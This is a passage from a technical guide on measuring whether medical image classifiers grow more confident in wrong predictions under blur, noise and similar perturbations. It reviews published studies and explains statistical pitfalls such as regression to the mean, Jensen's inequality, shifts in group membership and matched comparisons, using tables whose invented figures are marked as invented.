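The best protection against false positives is to name one main comparison before running the test, such as persistent errors under motion blur at level 3. For the rest, the tester can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among those declared significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank $k$ at which the p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and declares all results up to that rank significant. André and colleagues applied a correction of this type to 3,078 tests. Among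 62 comparisons, an isolated result would need a p-value below about 0.0008. With 20 independent persistent errors and the spread assumed above, reaching that threshold takes a mean rise of about 0.13. The tester can also leave the comparisons uncorrected if they are labelled exploratory, as in the X-ray editing study.

### When the reference diagnosis is wrong

An image counts as misclassified when the prediction differs from the reference label, but sometimes the label is wrong. Mislabelled images are overrepresented among the apparent errors because a good classifier will often disagree with a wrong label. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this on the ImageNet test images, which people have relabelled twice. About 11% of all the original labels were wrong, compared with 28% among the images that one standard network misclassified and 61% among those that all 66 classifiers in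 the main analysis misclassified.

Guo calculates the share of wrong labels among a classifier's apparent errors as $\pi c / f$, where $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, $c$ is the share of mislabelled images that the classifier appears to get wrong, and $f$ is its apparent error rate. Suppose that 4% of the 200 images, or 8, have wrong labels and the classifier disagrees with 6 of those labels. With an apparent error rate of 15%, the share is $0.04 \times 0.75 / 0.15 = 20\%$, so 6 of the 30 images initially counted as errors have wrong labels. If the model was right about these 6 and stayed right, they would all count as persistent errors, although any rise in confidence on them would be welcome.

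Medical labels are often doubtful. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, two experts reviewed samples from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. On CheXpert, each agreed with fewer than 40% of the labels for pneumonia and for a collapsed lung. They also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images, so one radiologist's opinion isn't enough to establish whether a label is correct.

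In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), radiologists re-read 25 knee X-rays originally graded 0 for arthritis on a scale of 0 to 4, and moved five of them to grade 2 or higher. The model under test had already called three of those five positive, so the new grades turned three false positives into correct diagnoses. But the new panel also graded higher in general, so its readers may simply have been stricter.

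Revising the labels can change the outcome recorded for many images. When Wei and colleagues applied revised ImageNet labels to the images re-photographed from a screen, 18% of the harmful flips and 16% of the changed errors moved to a different outcome category. Persistent errors doubled, from 4% to 8% of the images. The whole increase came from 38 images for which none of the revised labels was among the 200 classes the models could choose, so every answer counted as wrong. On the other 435 images, persistent errors became slightly less common.

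For a medical test, at least two readers should review the clean version of every image the model initially got wrong, without seeing the model's answer. They should also review a random sample of the images it initially got right, mixed in with the others. If they review only the apparent errors, relabelling can only raise the model's accuracy, because nobody checks for wrong answers that were marked correct. When time is short, they can start with the errors that several unrelated classifiers share. In the screen tests, a wrong answer persisted 61% of the time when at least three-quarters of the models from other families gave the same answer, and 27% of the time when at most a quarter did. Such agreement may be due to a wrong label or to a bias the models share, and only a reader can tell which.

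### A table to copy

The table below shows the results of the 200-image test for one perturbation at one severity level. The patient numbers, intervals and acceptance counts are invented placeholders for the tester to replace. The last column shows how many predictions were at or above a threshold of 0.80 before and after the perturbation. One patient can appear in several rows.

| Outcome | Images (patients) | Top-class confidence, change (95% interval) | Originally predicted class, change | True class, change | Accepted |
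|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained correct | 150 (126) | −0.06 (−0.09 to −0.03) | −0.06 | −0.06 | 140 → 118 |
| Harmful flip | 20 (17) | −0.08 (−0.16 to 0.00) | −0.56 | −0.56 | 11 → 6 |
| **All initially correct** | 170 (135) | −0.06 (−0.09 to −0.03) | −0.12 | −0.12 | 151 → 124 |
| Correction | 6 (6) | +0.09 (−0.07 to 0.25) | −0.42 | +0.41 | 1 → 2 |
| Persistent error | 20 (8) | +0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) | +0.09 | −0.09 | 6 → 11 |
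| Changed error | 4 (4) | +0.05 (−0.19 to 0.29) | −0.40 | −0.05 | 0 → 1 |
| **All initially wrong** | 30 (16) | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | −0.08 | +0.02 | 7 → 14 |

Before the perturbation, there are 7 accepted errors, meaning wrong predictions above the threshold. Afterwards there are 18, made up of 6 harmful flips, 11 persistent errors and 1 changed error. The linked file also gives the number of accepted correct predictions that became accepted errors (here, say, 4) and the number of correct predictions that were no longer accepted (24).

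A note under the table should give the perturbation's parameters, the clean and perturbed accuracy, how the tester chose the threshold, the number of comparisons in the whole study, and the persistent-error line recalculated with the reviewed labels. A full suite produces 62 such tables per model, too many for the body of a paper. The body can include the persistent-error lines with their image and patient counts, and the rest can go in a supplement with the per-image file. The number of persistent errors usually changes with severity, because when the model loses confidence in a wrong answer, its prediction tends to change and the image leaves the row. To show a trend across severity levels, the tester should add a line for the images that kept the same wrong class at all five.

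## What studies have found about confidence on wrong predictions

The most direct evidence would be the average signed change in confidence on persistent errors (images misclassified both before and after perturbation), measured separately for each type of medical image and each perturbation. Such figures are very hard to find. Most medical robustness studies report accuracy, sometimes with a calibration score for the whole test set, but neither shows how confidence changed on the images the model had already misclassified.

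Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification*, tested a network that detects fractures of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. They measured its accuracy on 640 X-rays and on 43 altered versions of that test set. Blur reduced accuracy the most, while a filter that boosts local contrast made the network miss more fractures. The filter therefore probably lowered the predicted probability of a fracture on many images. Lowering it for fractures the network had already missed would make the network more confident in those wrong predictions, but accuracy alone can't show whether this happened.

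Calibration scores for the whole test set also reveal little about confidence on wrong predictions. *A spatial adaptive multi-scale ConvNeXt framework*, a study of retinal OCT scans, reports that noise, blur and brightness changes did not affect expected calibration error or the Brier score. Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true answer. But this classifier was right on 98.39% of the clean scans. If confidence on the remaining 1.6% had jumped by 0.3, mean confidence over the test set would have risen by only 0.005. *An Interpretable Chest X-ray Classification Framework Using Prototype Memory and Counterfactual Consistency* reports the same two measures for each type of perturbation, but it also pools right and wrong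 predictions.

According to *CalCErt*, existing methods for formal guarantees almost always certify that the predicted class will stay the same, without covering how confidence behaves.

### Studies that follow individual predictions

The study by Sui and colleagues comes closest to the right measurement, using everyday pictures. It separates the questions a model first answered wrongly from those it first answered correctly. It tracks both the distance between confidence and correctness and the normalised entropy, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when every option has the same share. If an answer stays wrong while the distance grows and the entropy falls, the model has become more confident in an error. For example, the probabilities for the persistent error in the earlier three-class table went from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.79, 0.11 and 0.10, so its distance grew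 by 0.09 and its entropy fell from 0.73 to 0.60.

Their results include cases of what they call erroneous overconfidence, but on the questions that models first answered wrongly, reliability improved slightly on average as the image degradation became more severe. This counts against the idea that degrading an image usually makes models more confident in their wrong answers.

This result is weaker counter-evidence than it looks, because corrections also improve the average. In the invented 200-image test, the 20 persistent errors gained 0.09 in confidence, but six corrections offset this, so the average distance for all 30 initially wrong images hardly changed. The choice of questions also matters. Sui and colleagues started with 4,000 questions and dropped any that one of three small models answered the same way at every severity level of every corruption. After a further selection, they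 kept 849. This makes the test more sensitive, but it probably removes many of the stable wrong answers that matter most here.

For medical images, Kalita and Singh's results at least limit how much confidence could have risen on average on misclassified images. On OCTMNIST, where many wrong predictions persisted under perturbation, they report the mean absolute change in confidence over six mild perturbations. The change was 0.053 for ResNet-18 across all 1,000 test scans, of which the network misclassified 37.1%. If confidence had changed only on the misclassified scans, and only upwards, the average rise on them would have been 0.053 / 0.371 = 0.14. The same calculation gives limits between 0.11 and 0.15 for all seven networks in the main comparison. The actual rise could be much smaller, or confidence could have fallen. One of the six perturbations had no effect on these scans, so the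 limit for the other five is a fifth higher.

#### One pixel in a breast ultrasound image

In *One Pixel Can Change the Diagnosis*, Huang, Sahel and colleagues (2025) describe medical images on which a perturbation produced a more confident wrong answer. They tested a ResNet-50 classifier on BUSI, a collection of breast ultrasound images, and changed a single pixel. In one experiment, an algorithm searched for a pixel change that would fool the network. In the other, they set one pixel to black to imitate device noise.

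The researchers measured uncertainty mainly with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same image through the network many times, with different random parts switched off each time. The more the outputs differ, the higher the uncertainty. They also recorded the probability the network assigned to its top class.

The adversarial pixel made 17 correct predictions wrong, and the black pixel made 29 wrong. Average uncertainty rose by every measure, both on these images and on those that stayed correct. Uncertainty had already been higher on the misclassified images before the change, which suggests that many of them were near the decision boundary. At certain locations, however, a single black pixel changed the prediction and lowered the uncertainty, leaving the network's confidence in the wrong diagnosis higher than its earlier confidence in the right one.

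All 46 of these cases are harmful flips. The study shows that a network can be more confident in a new error than in the correct answer it replaced. It doesn't show that confidence rose on an image the network had already misclassified, and its average results suggest that uncertainty increased. A single black pixel is an unusual fault in ultrasound, where a dead probe element tends to darken a whole strip. The result is therefore better evidence of how fragile the network was than of how often this would happen in a clinic.

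### How often confidence falls in the expected order

The 2022 pathology benchmark by Zhang, Sun and colleagues is based on the premise that a pathologist becomes less sure as an image gets worse, so a classifier's confidence should also fall at each severity level. Its corruption error of confidence (CEC) counts how often confidence doesn't fall. The benchmark pools right and wrong predictions.

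Each image and corruption gives six confidence values, one for the clean image and one for each of the five levels. Six values form 15 pairs. A pair is in the wrong order if the more damaged image has the higher confidence. With $K(x,c)$ the number of such pairs for image $x$ and corruption $c$, averaged over $N_v$ images and $N_c$ corruptions,

$$\text{CEC} = \frac{1}{N_v N_c}\sum_{c}\sum_{x}\frac{K(x,c)}{15}.$$

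The table applies this to two invented images.

| | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Wrong pairs | CEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 7 of 15 | 47% |
| Image B | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 7 of 15 | 47% |

For both images, confidence is higher at level 5 than in all five other versions, which gives five wrong pairs. Confidence is also higher at levels 2 and 3 than at level 1, which gives the other two. Both images get the same score even though image A's confidence barely changes and image B's almost doubles between levels 4 and 5.

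Across 13 networks and two datasets, 35% to 55% of the pairs were in the wrong order. Zhang, Sun and colleagues call this a terrible result, and it is close to the 50% expected from a random order. But a network that handles a corruption well can also score about 50%. If a pen mark in the corner of a slide doesn't affect the diagnosis, confidence may stay near 0.99 and vary only in the third decimal place, in no particular order. This might be why networks in the benchmark whose accuracy held up better tended to have worse CEC scores.

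A score well above 50% means confidence rose more often than it fell. On lymph-node patches with altered hue, scores ranged from 48.31% for the best network to 72.54% for the worst. So for at least one network, confidence usually rose as the hue change got stronger.

These figures may be too high. The paper's text describes comparing all 15 pairs in the sequence, but its printed formula divides by 10, the number of pairs among five values. If the software followed the printed formula, all the scores are 1.5 times what they should be. The overall range would then be about 24% to 36%, and the worst score for hue would drop to 48%, which no longer suggests a rise. The published code is worth checking before relying on the 72.54%.

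Even with the right divisor, the scores give almost no information about confidence on misclassified patches. ResNet34 misclassified 11.22% of the clean lymph-node patches and had a CEC of 43.47%. Confidence on those misclassified patches could have fallen at every step, with none of their pairs in the wrong order and a CEC of 49% for the initially correct patches, or risen at every step, with all of their pairs in the wrong order and a CEC of 36% for the initially correct patches.

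### Overconfidence on noisy photographs

Kalita and Singh also tested 14 networks on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small everyday photographs with 19 corruptions at five severity levels. Under the four kinds of noise, mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.38 on average, a larger gap than for any other family of corruptions. The gap also grows when accuracy falls, so it does not by itself show that confidence rose on any image.

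In the same study, a ResNet-20 with a retrained final layer had an accuracy of 0.921 and a mean confidence of 0.963 on clean photographs. The next table shows those two figures with two invented results under noise, each with a gap of 0.38 between confidence and accuracy.

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Change in mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 0.921 | 0.963 | 0.04 | |
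| Noise, first possibility | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| Noise, second possibility | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.38 | +0.02 |

Confidence could have dropped by about 0.08 on every photograph in the first case, but it must have risen on some photographs in the second. The gap alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

The gap does set a minimum for how confident the wrong answers were under noise. If $O$ is the overconfidence, $a$ the accuracy, and $\bar{c}_R$ and $\bar{c}_W$ the mean confidence on right and wrong answers, all measured on the noisy images, then

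$$O = (1-a)\,\bar{c}_W - a\,(1-\bar{c}_R), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \bar{c}_W \ge \frac{O}{1-a}.$$

With an overconfidence of 0.38 and an accuracy of 0.50, wrong answers had a mean confidence of at least 0.76, which is high for a task with ten classes. But if accuracy fell from 0.921 to 0.50, the network had correctly classified at least 84% of the misclassified photographs before the noise was added. The mean would therefore mostly reflect harmful flips, as in the ultrasound study, rather than persistent errors.

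#### The same gap in medical questions

*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar gap on medical images. It tested 40 models that handle both images and text on 24,894 questions, covering 18 kinds of image damage and seven types of scan or photograph. Three radiologists set the severity levels. The milder level left the diagnostic features intact, and the more severe one made diagnosis difficult but still possible.

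The study treats agreement between repeated runs as confidence. Each model answered a question ten times, and its confidence was 1 minus the normalised entropy of its answers. This score is not a probability. With four options, a model that gives one answer nine times and another once scores 0.77, not 0.90, so subtracting accuracy from the score gives only a rough measure of overconfidence.

Liu and colleagues report that the gap between confidence and accuracy widened as severity rose, and call this an "AI Dunning-Kruger Effect". Their definition requires accuracy to fall while the gap stays the same or grows, so a model can meet it even if its confidence goes down. Accuracy fell by only 3.0 percentage points on average across all models, so a small or uncertain fall in confidence could still leave the gap no narrower. The result is good evidence that confidence did not fall as far as accuracy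 across many types of medical image. However, the score covers all answers together, so it does not show how confidence changed on the questions each model had first got wrong.

### Confidence that a model puts into words

*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* uses another kind of confidence, which the models state themselves. The experimenters asked each of four models to give an answer and score every option from 0 to 100, and told it the scores need not add up to 100.

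Unlike a softmax probability, a stated score is part of the text the model writes, so it depends on the wording of the request and on how such numbers appeared in the training data. The model can give every option a 10 or every option a 95. This is useful for a blank picture, where low scores for every option are reasonable. A softmax classifier cannot give low scores to every option because its probabilities must add up to 1. But a stated 95 may not match the probability the model computed for that answer.

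When the experimenters replaced or removed the mammogram, "none of the above" became the right answer, and the models' stated confidence in their chosen answers generally stayed near 90 to 100. That high confidence was a mistake only when a model chose a different answer. The table shows how often models chose "none of the above" for BI-RADS, the standard categories for reporting a mammogram.

| Model | "None of the above", real mammogram | "None of the above", image replaced or removed |
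|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Lingshu | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 62.8% | 91.7% |
| InternVL3 | 13.7% | 91.0% |

MedGemma never chose the right option without a mammogram, so all its high scores in that condition were for wrong answers. Its average score for the correct option fell from 60.3 with the real image to nearly zero without it. Qwen2-VL and InternVL3 were right about nine times in ten, and high confidence in those answers is appropriate. Some scores fell outside the range of 90 to 100. For example, when InternVL3 received no image and chose "none of the above", it gave that option a score close to 0.

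The test therefore shows that confidence failed to fall under a more extreme condition than blur or noise, but not that it rose.

Stated confidence may have little room to rise. *Confident but Unreliable* (2026) tested six vision-language models on unperturbed brain MRI scans. The most accurate, Gemma-4-12B, had a mean stated confidence of 0.968 on its wrong answers, so a perturbation could have raised that average by at most 0.032. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) found that the same model's confidence depended on which answer it gave and hardly at all on whether the answer was right. Its mean confidence was 0.969 when it correctly reported a tumour, 0.970 when it wrongly reported one, and 0.905 when it reported none, whether or not that was correct. A perturbation that made this model switch from "no tumour" to "tumour" would probably raise its stated confidence by about 0.06, regardless of which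 answer was correct.

A vision-language model's internal probabilities may be more informative than the confidence it states. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compares the two for the same predictions on degraded images. It concludes that the internal probabilities help to identify errors in the two models it tested, while the stated confidence does not. A perturbation study of such a model should therefore record both if the software gives access to them.

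Some models also seem to judge image damage poorly. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer, 2026) had 16 models rate the quality of medical images from 1 to 5. Pixelation lowered the ratings by about 21% on average, but brightness changes lowered them by less than 1%, and some ratings of corrupted mammograms rose by as much as 31%. A quality rating is different from confidence in a diagnosis, but a model that rates a damaged mammogram above the clean one is unlikely to state lower confidence because of the damage.

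### What each study measured

The table lists the studies roughly by how directly they bear on persistent errors. None reports the average signed change for persistent errors on medical images.

| Study | Images | Measure of confidence | Predictions covered | Rise, failure to fall, or neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sui and colleagues | everyday pictures, 19 corruptions | probabilities of the answer options | initially wrong, reported separately | neither on average; some cases of growing confidence in errors |
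| Kalita and Singh, retinal scans | OCT, six mild perturbations | absolute change in softmax confidence | all | neither; any average rise on initially wrong scans was at most about 0.15 over the six perturbations |
| Huang and colleagues | breast ultrasound, one changed pixel | variation under dropout, top-class probability | initially correct | rise at some pixel locations; a fall on average |
| Zhang, Sun and colleagues | lymph-node and cervical cell images, nine corruptions | order of softmax confidence across severity levels | all | frequent failure to fall; possible rise under changes of hue |
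| Liu and colleagues | seven types of medical image, 18 kinds of damage | agreement between repeated answers | all | failure to fall as far as accuracy |
| Kalita and Singh, photographs | CIFAR-10-C, four kinds of noise | mean softmax confidence minus accuracy | all | failure to fall as far as accuracy; a rise is possible but not shown |
| *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* | mammograms, replaced or removed | stated score from 0 to 100 | all | failure to fall, with exceptions |
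| *Confident but Unreliable* and *Answer or Defer?* | brain MRI, unperturbed | stated confidence | right and wrong, reported separately | neither; confidence on errors was already high |

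## When the way of averaging produces the rise

Suppose a tester blurs a set of misclassified scans and finds that mean confidence has risen by 0.09. The model may tend to predict "normal" whenever fine detail disappears, but a perturbation that shifts predictions in random directions, without favouring wrong answers, can produce the same rise. The tester has to rule out this second explanation before attributing the rise to the model.

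### Errors start near the boundary

With two classes, the margin alone determines the confidence. The table shows one wrong and one correct prediction under a hypothetical perturbation that shifts every margin by 2, half the time towards the class the model first predicted and half the time away from it.

| | Clean margin | Clean confidence | After +2 | After −2 | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
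| Wrong prediction | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.924 | 0.818 (other class) | 0.871 |
| Correct prediction | 4.0 | 0.982 | 0.998 | 0.881 | 0.939 |

Average confidence rises by 0.25 on the wrong prediction and falls by 0.04 on the correct one, although the perturbation is the same for both. A shift of −2 moves the misclassified image across the decision boundary, to a margin of 1.5 in favour of the other class. Two-class confidence lies between 0.5 and 1, so an image that starts at 0.622 has much more room to rise than to fall, while one that starts at 0.982 has much more room to fall.

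This calculation doesn't use the true label, so a correct prediction with a margin of 0.5 would also average 0.871. With shifts of ±2, any image with a margin below about 1.4, or a confidence below about 0.80, gains confidence on average.

The two groups move in opposite directions because errors tend to have small margins. In Kalita and Singh's tests of networks with fixed ImageNet features and a newly trained final layer, a randomly chosen correct prediction had a larger margin than a randomly chosen wrong one about 87% of the time, and 77% of the time on the retinal scans. The effect may be weaker on scans like these because more of the errors lie far from the boundary.

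The pattern doesn't depend on the shifts being exactly 2, which is an artificial choice. If the shifts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, average confidence rises to about 0.78 for the wrong prediction and falls to about 0.94 for the correct one.

This kind of rise still matters in a clinic. At an acceptance threshold of 0.80, a shift of 2 in either direction lets the first image skip human review, and the accepted answer is wrong half the time.

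### The bend in the probability curve

The rise on the wrong prediction also depends on whether the tester tracks the probability of the top class or of the originally predicted class. The latter ends up at 0.924 or 0.182, an average of 0.553. Across these two outcomes, top-class confidence rises by 0.25 on average, while the probability of the originally predicted class falls by 0.07.

The reason is the shape of the logistic function $\sigma$, which turns a two-class margin into a probability $p$. Its second derivative,

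$$\sigma'' = p(1-p)(1-2p),$$

is positive when $p$ is below one half, where the curve bends upwards (is convex), and negative above one half, where it bends downwards (is concave). Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Jensen inequality* gives the general rule for a convex function $f$ and non-negative weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1:

$$f\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i x_i\Big) \le \sum_i \lambda_i f(x_i).$$

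The inequality reverses for a concave function. Shifts that average zero and never cross the midpoint therefore lower the mean probability of a class that starts above one half and raise it for a class that starts below. The curvature causes the whole effect, since a straight line would give equality.

The image at margin 0.5 does cross the midpoint, where Jensen's inequality alone can't settle the direction. For equal and opposite shifts of size $d$ from a margin $m$, there is an exact answer:

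$$\frac{\sigma(m+d)+\sigma(m-d)}{2} = \frac12 + \frac{\sinh m}{2(\cosh m + \cosh d)}.$$

The denominator grows with $d$, so the average is always closer to one half than the starting value. Top-class confidence behaves differently because it equals $\sigma(|m|)$, which has a V-shaped kink at a margin of zero. The kink makes the average rise near the boundary, and the downward bend of the curve makes it fall farther away.

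With three or more classes, fixing the class doesn't guarantee a fall, because the top class can have a probability below one half. Suppose it starts at 0.35, so its log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, are −0.62. Adding 1 to its logit and leaving the others alone raises the log-odds by 1, which gives a probability of 0.594. Subtracting 1 instead gives 0.165. The average of the two is 0.380, which is 0.03 higher than the starting probability even though the logit moved up as often and as far as it moved down.

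Log-odds avoid the problem, since their average change is zero in every example so far. A tester who wants to know how much the bend contributes to a change in probability can estimate it. For a normally distributed margin with mean $m$ and variance $v$, a good approximation is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(x)] \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+0.37\,v}}\right).$$

At $m = 0.5$ and $v = 4$, this gives 0.58, so random shifts of that size would by themselves lower the probability of the originally predicted class from 0.62 to 0.58. *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings* (2017) reports an error below 2% for a fixed formula of this kind, and much larger errors for Taylor expansions. The second-order expansion, $\sigma(m) + \tfrac12 v\,\sigma''(m)$, gives 0.51 here, which is also a decrease but more than twice as large.

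### Regression to the mean

Part of a classifier's confidence on a clean image may be due to luck. For example, fine grain in an X-ray might happen to resemble one of the classes, and a blur would remove it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* explains a similar effect in students' exam marks. A very high midterm mark probably includes some luck, so the final mark will on average be less extreme.

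This is regression to the mean, which occurs whenever two measurements of the same thing are imperfectly correlated. *Regression to the mean* (2005) describes how it can make natural variation look like real change, especially when measurement error is large or when researchers follow up only a subgroup chosen by its first measurement. Selecting images that were initially misclassified has much the same effect as selecting images with low initial confidence, because misclassified images have low confidence on average.

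The size of the effect depends on the regression slope, which is the correlation $r$ multiplied by the ratio of the second standard deviation to the first. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* gives the example that, if the correlation between parents' and children's heights is 0.5, parents one standard deviation above average height are expected to have children half a standard deviation above it.

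The invented 200-image test from earlier can be treated in the same way. Its 30 initially wrong images had a mean clean confidence of 0.664, compared with 0.883 for all images, and the overall mean after perturbation was 0.842. If confidence varies equally before and after, regression predicts a mean for the wrong images of

$$0.842 + r\,(0.664 - 0.883).$$

A correlation of 0.43 gives 0.75, which accounts for the entire observed rise to 0.749. A correlation of 0.9 gives 0.645, a slight fall, so the rise would need another explanation. The tester can calculate the correlation from the linked file. This is only a rough guide because the relationship between the two confidences is rarely linear. If the perturbation also spreads the scores out, the slope can reach 1, at which point the groups stop converging.

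"Regression to the mean" describes the data but doesn't identify a cause. *Scientific Misunderstanding* points out that the expected direction depends on the comparison group. A wrong prediction with a confidence of 0.75 is below the average for all images (0.88) but above the average for wrong ones (0.66), so one could "expect" it to rise or fall. The direction also depends on the quantity measured. The probability of the true class is unusually low on misclassified images, so regression tends to raise it, which weakens the wrong answer when there are two classes. Regression can thus raise mean confidence in the initially wrong group by correcting some of its images, but it gives no reason to expect the remaining errors to become more confident.

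### Images that join or leave the group

Many evaluations average confidence over the images misclassified at each severity level. That set of images changes from level to level, so the average can rise even if no image gains confidence. The table shows an invented test of 100 images.

| | Images | Clean confidence | Perturbed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 80 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
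| Right, then wrong | 10 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Wrong both times | 10 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| **Mean among correct predictions** | 90 → 80 | 0.948 | 0.950 |
| **Mean among errors** | 10 → 20 | 0.650 | 0.725 |
| **Mean of all images** | 100 | 0.918 | 0.905 |

The ten original errors lost confidence, but the ten new errors had a confidence of 0.85, so mean confidence among errors rose by 0.075. The mean among correct predictions also rose slightly, because the newly misclassified images had lower confidence than the rest. Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon. The overall mean fell, since no image's confidence rose.

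Mean confidence among errors can also rise when the perturbation corrects low-confidence errors, which removes them from the average. If five errors start at a confidence of 0.55 and five at 0.75, and the perturbation corrects the first five, the mean rises from 0.65 to 0.75 even if confidence on the other five doesn't change.

*What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* measured the size of this effect for correct predictions on everyday photographs. Under digital corruptions, the true-class probability fell on images that stayed correctly classified. Comparing all correct predictions before and after corruption, class by class but without matching each image to its perturbed version, understated that fall by an average of 1.00 percentage point. For photographs of printed images, the understatement was 0.66 points. Both differences are small, but the bias could be much larger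 for errors, because a perturbation that removes a tenth of the correct predictions may double the number of errors.

The printed images also show that a linked average can depend heavily on the choice of test conditions. The mean fall was 43.84 points over all combinations of model and condition in which at least one image stayed correct, but 21.06 points over those with at least 20 such images. Under the harshest conditions only a handful of images stay correct, yet each of those combinations counts as much in the average as one with hundreds.

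#### Keeping only images that did not flip

Fixing the membership in advance keeps newly misclassified images out of the average, but looking only at persistent errors reintroduces selection. In the first example, a wrong prediction with margin 0.5 stays wrong only when the shift is +2, so confidence on persistent errors with that starting margin always rises from 0.622 to 0.924. Shifts away from the wrong class were just as common, but they changed the predictions and so removed those images from the group. With normally distributed shifts, the mean confidence on persistent errors would be about 0.80.

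So the persistent-error line recommended earlier is needed to describe what happened, but a rise in it is weak evidence about the cause. A line restricted to images that kept the same wrong class at all five severity levels is even more selective, because an image is excluded if its predicted class changes at any level.

### Three checks

The main comparison should use the same images and the same class throughout. The tester takes every image the model initially misclassified, including those whose predicted class later changes, and tracks the probability of the class the model first predicted. The tester should also report the average change in that class's log-odds, to remove the effect of the nonlinear relationship between log-odds and probability.

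The remaining step is to compare misclassified and correctly classified images that had the same clean margin. In Kalita and Singh's theory, the confidence after a perturbation depends only on the clean logits and on how far each logit moves, so groups with different clean logits can show different changes in confidence even if their logits moved identically. If the clean logits match, any remaining difference must come from the movement.

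They sorted the images from each run into ten equal groups by clean margin and compared right and wrong predictions within every group that had at least five of each. The logits moved by about the same amount for both. The same grouping also works for signed changes in confidence, and the next table applies it to 200 invented images and the shifts of ±2.

| Clean margin | Initially wrong images | Mean change | Initially correct images | Mean change |
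|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 | +0.25 | 18 | +0.25 |
| 2.5 | 4 | −0.12 | 42 | −0.12 |
| 4.0 | 2 | −0.04 | 120 | −0.04 |
| All | 20 | +0.15 | 180 | −0.03 |

The bottom row suggests that the perturbation makes the model more confident in its errors and less confident in its correct answers. Within each row, the two groups behave identically. To express this in one number, the tester can average the within-band differences, weighted by where the errors lie:

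$$\text{excess rise} = \sum_b w_b\,\big(\Delta_{\text{wrong},b} - \Delta_{\text{correct},b}\big),$$

where $w_b$ is the share of the initially wrong images in band $b$. The excess here is zero. The same calculation works for the originally predicted class and for log-odds. For persistent errors, the right comparison is with retained correct predictions in the same band, since both have passed the same filter of not flipping.

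Requiring at least five images per group would drop the last two rows of this table, which contain only four and two errors. A matched comparison will most often leave out the errors with the largest margins, which are the most dangerous in a clinic. Wider bands and a larger test set both help, and the tester should state how many errors the comparison covers.

With more than two classes, images with the same margin can still differ in confidence, so it is better to match on both. It also helps to match on the predicted class. If blur pushed every image towards "normal" and most errors were missed pneumonias, confidence would rise on the errors and fall on correctly detected pneumonias, even at equal margins. But it would also rise on healthy patients correctly classified as normal, so a comparison within the predicted class would show that the rise is not specific to errors.

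#### When matching misleads

Matching on a first measurement can introduce regression to the mean. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* describes this for studies that match treated and untreated groups on earlier outcomes, where matching sometimes reduces bias and sometimes creates it.

Suppose that wrong predictions have a mean margin of 1 and correct ones a mean of 4, and that the tester compares images from both groups at 2.5. For the wrong group 2.5 is unusually high, and for the correct group unusually low. If the perturbation leaves each group's mean and spread unchanged, with a correlation of 0.8 between clean and perturbed margins, the expected margins afterwards are

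$$1 + 0.8 \times 1.5 = 2.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 4 - 0.8 \times 1.5 = 2.8.$$

The gap of 0.6 appeared only because each image drifted back towards its own group. This bias makes a rise on errors harder to detect, so a positive excess is stronger evidence of a rise, and a result near zero is weaker evidence against one. One remedy is to match images on their average margin over several very mildly altered copies, which is less affected by chance than a single reading, and to leave those copies out of the measured change.

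The plain change and the matched comparison can differ even when both are correct, because they measure different things. *Correcting for a Baseline Difference in Group Comparisons on a Binary Outcome* makes this point about medical studies whose groups differ at the start. A hospital setting a triage threshold needs the plain change in top-class confidence, while a researcher studying whether the model behaves differently on its errors needs the matched comparison.

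### What a remaining rise implies

If confidence in the original wrong class still rises when the group of misclassified images is held fixed, and rises more than confidence in correct predictions with the same clean logits, then the perturbation changed the two groups' logits differently. It probably pushed the misclassified images towards their wrong class.

Checking the mean log-odds can confirm whether averaging produced the rise. Suppose that nine out of ten perturbations add 1 to a log-odds margin of 0.5 and the tenth subtracts 9. The mean log-odds stay at 0.5, but the mean probability of the original, wrong class rises from 0.622 to 0.736. The nine small gains in probability outweigh the one large loss, which is limited because probability can't fall below zero. If the mean log-odds also rise, the perturbations are, on average, pushing the classifier towards the wrong class.

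A net push alone isn't enough to determine its cause. The model may rely on a shortcut, or the training data may have contained too many normal scans. The perturbation may also have erased the only visible sign of disease, or some of the reference labels may be wrong.

An excess of zero does not rule out a fault in the model either. If blur moves every image towards "normal", right and wrong predictions of "normal" gain confidence equally, so the excess is zero. The mean log-odds of both groups would still rise, whereas random shifts centred on zero would not raise it.

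## When the model or its training data causes the rise

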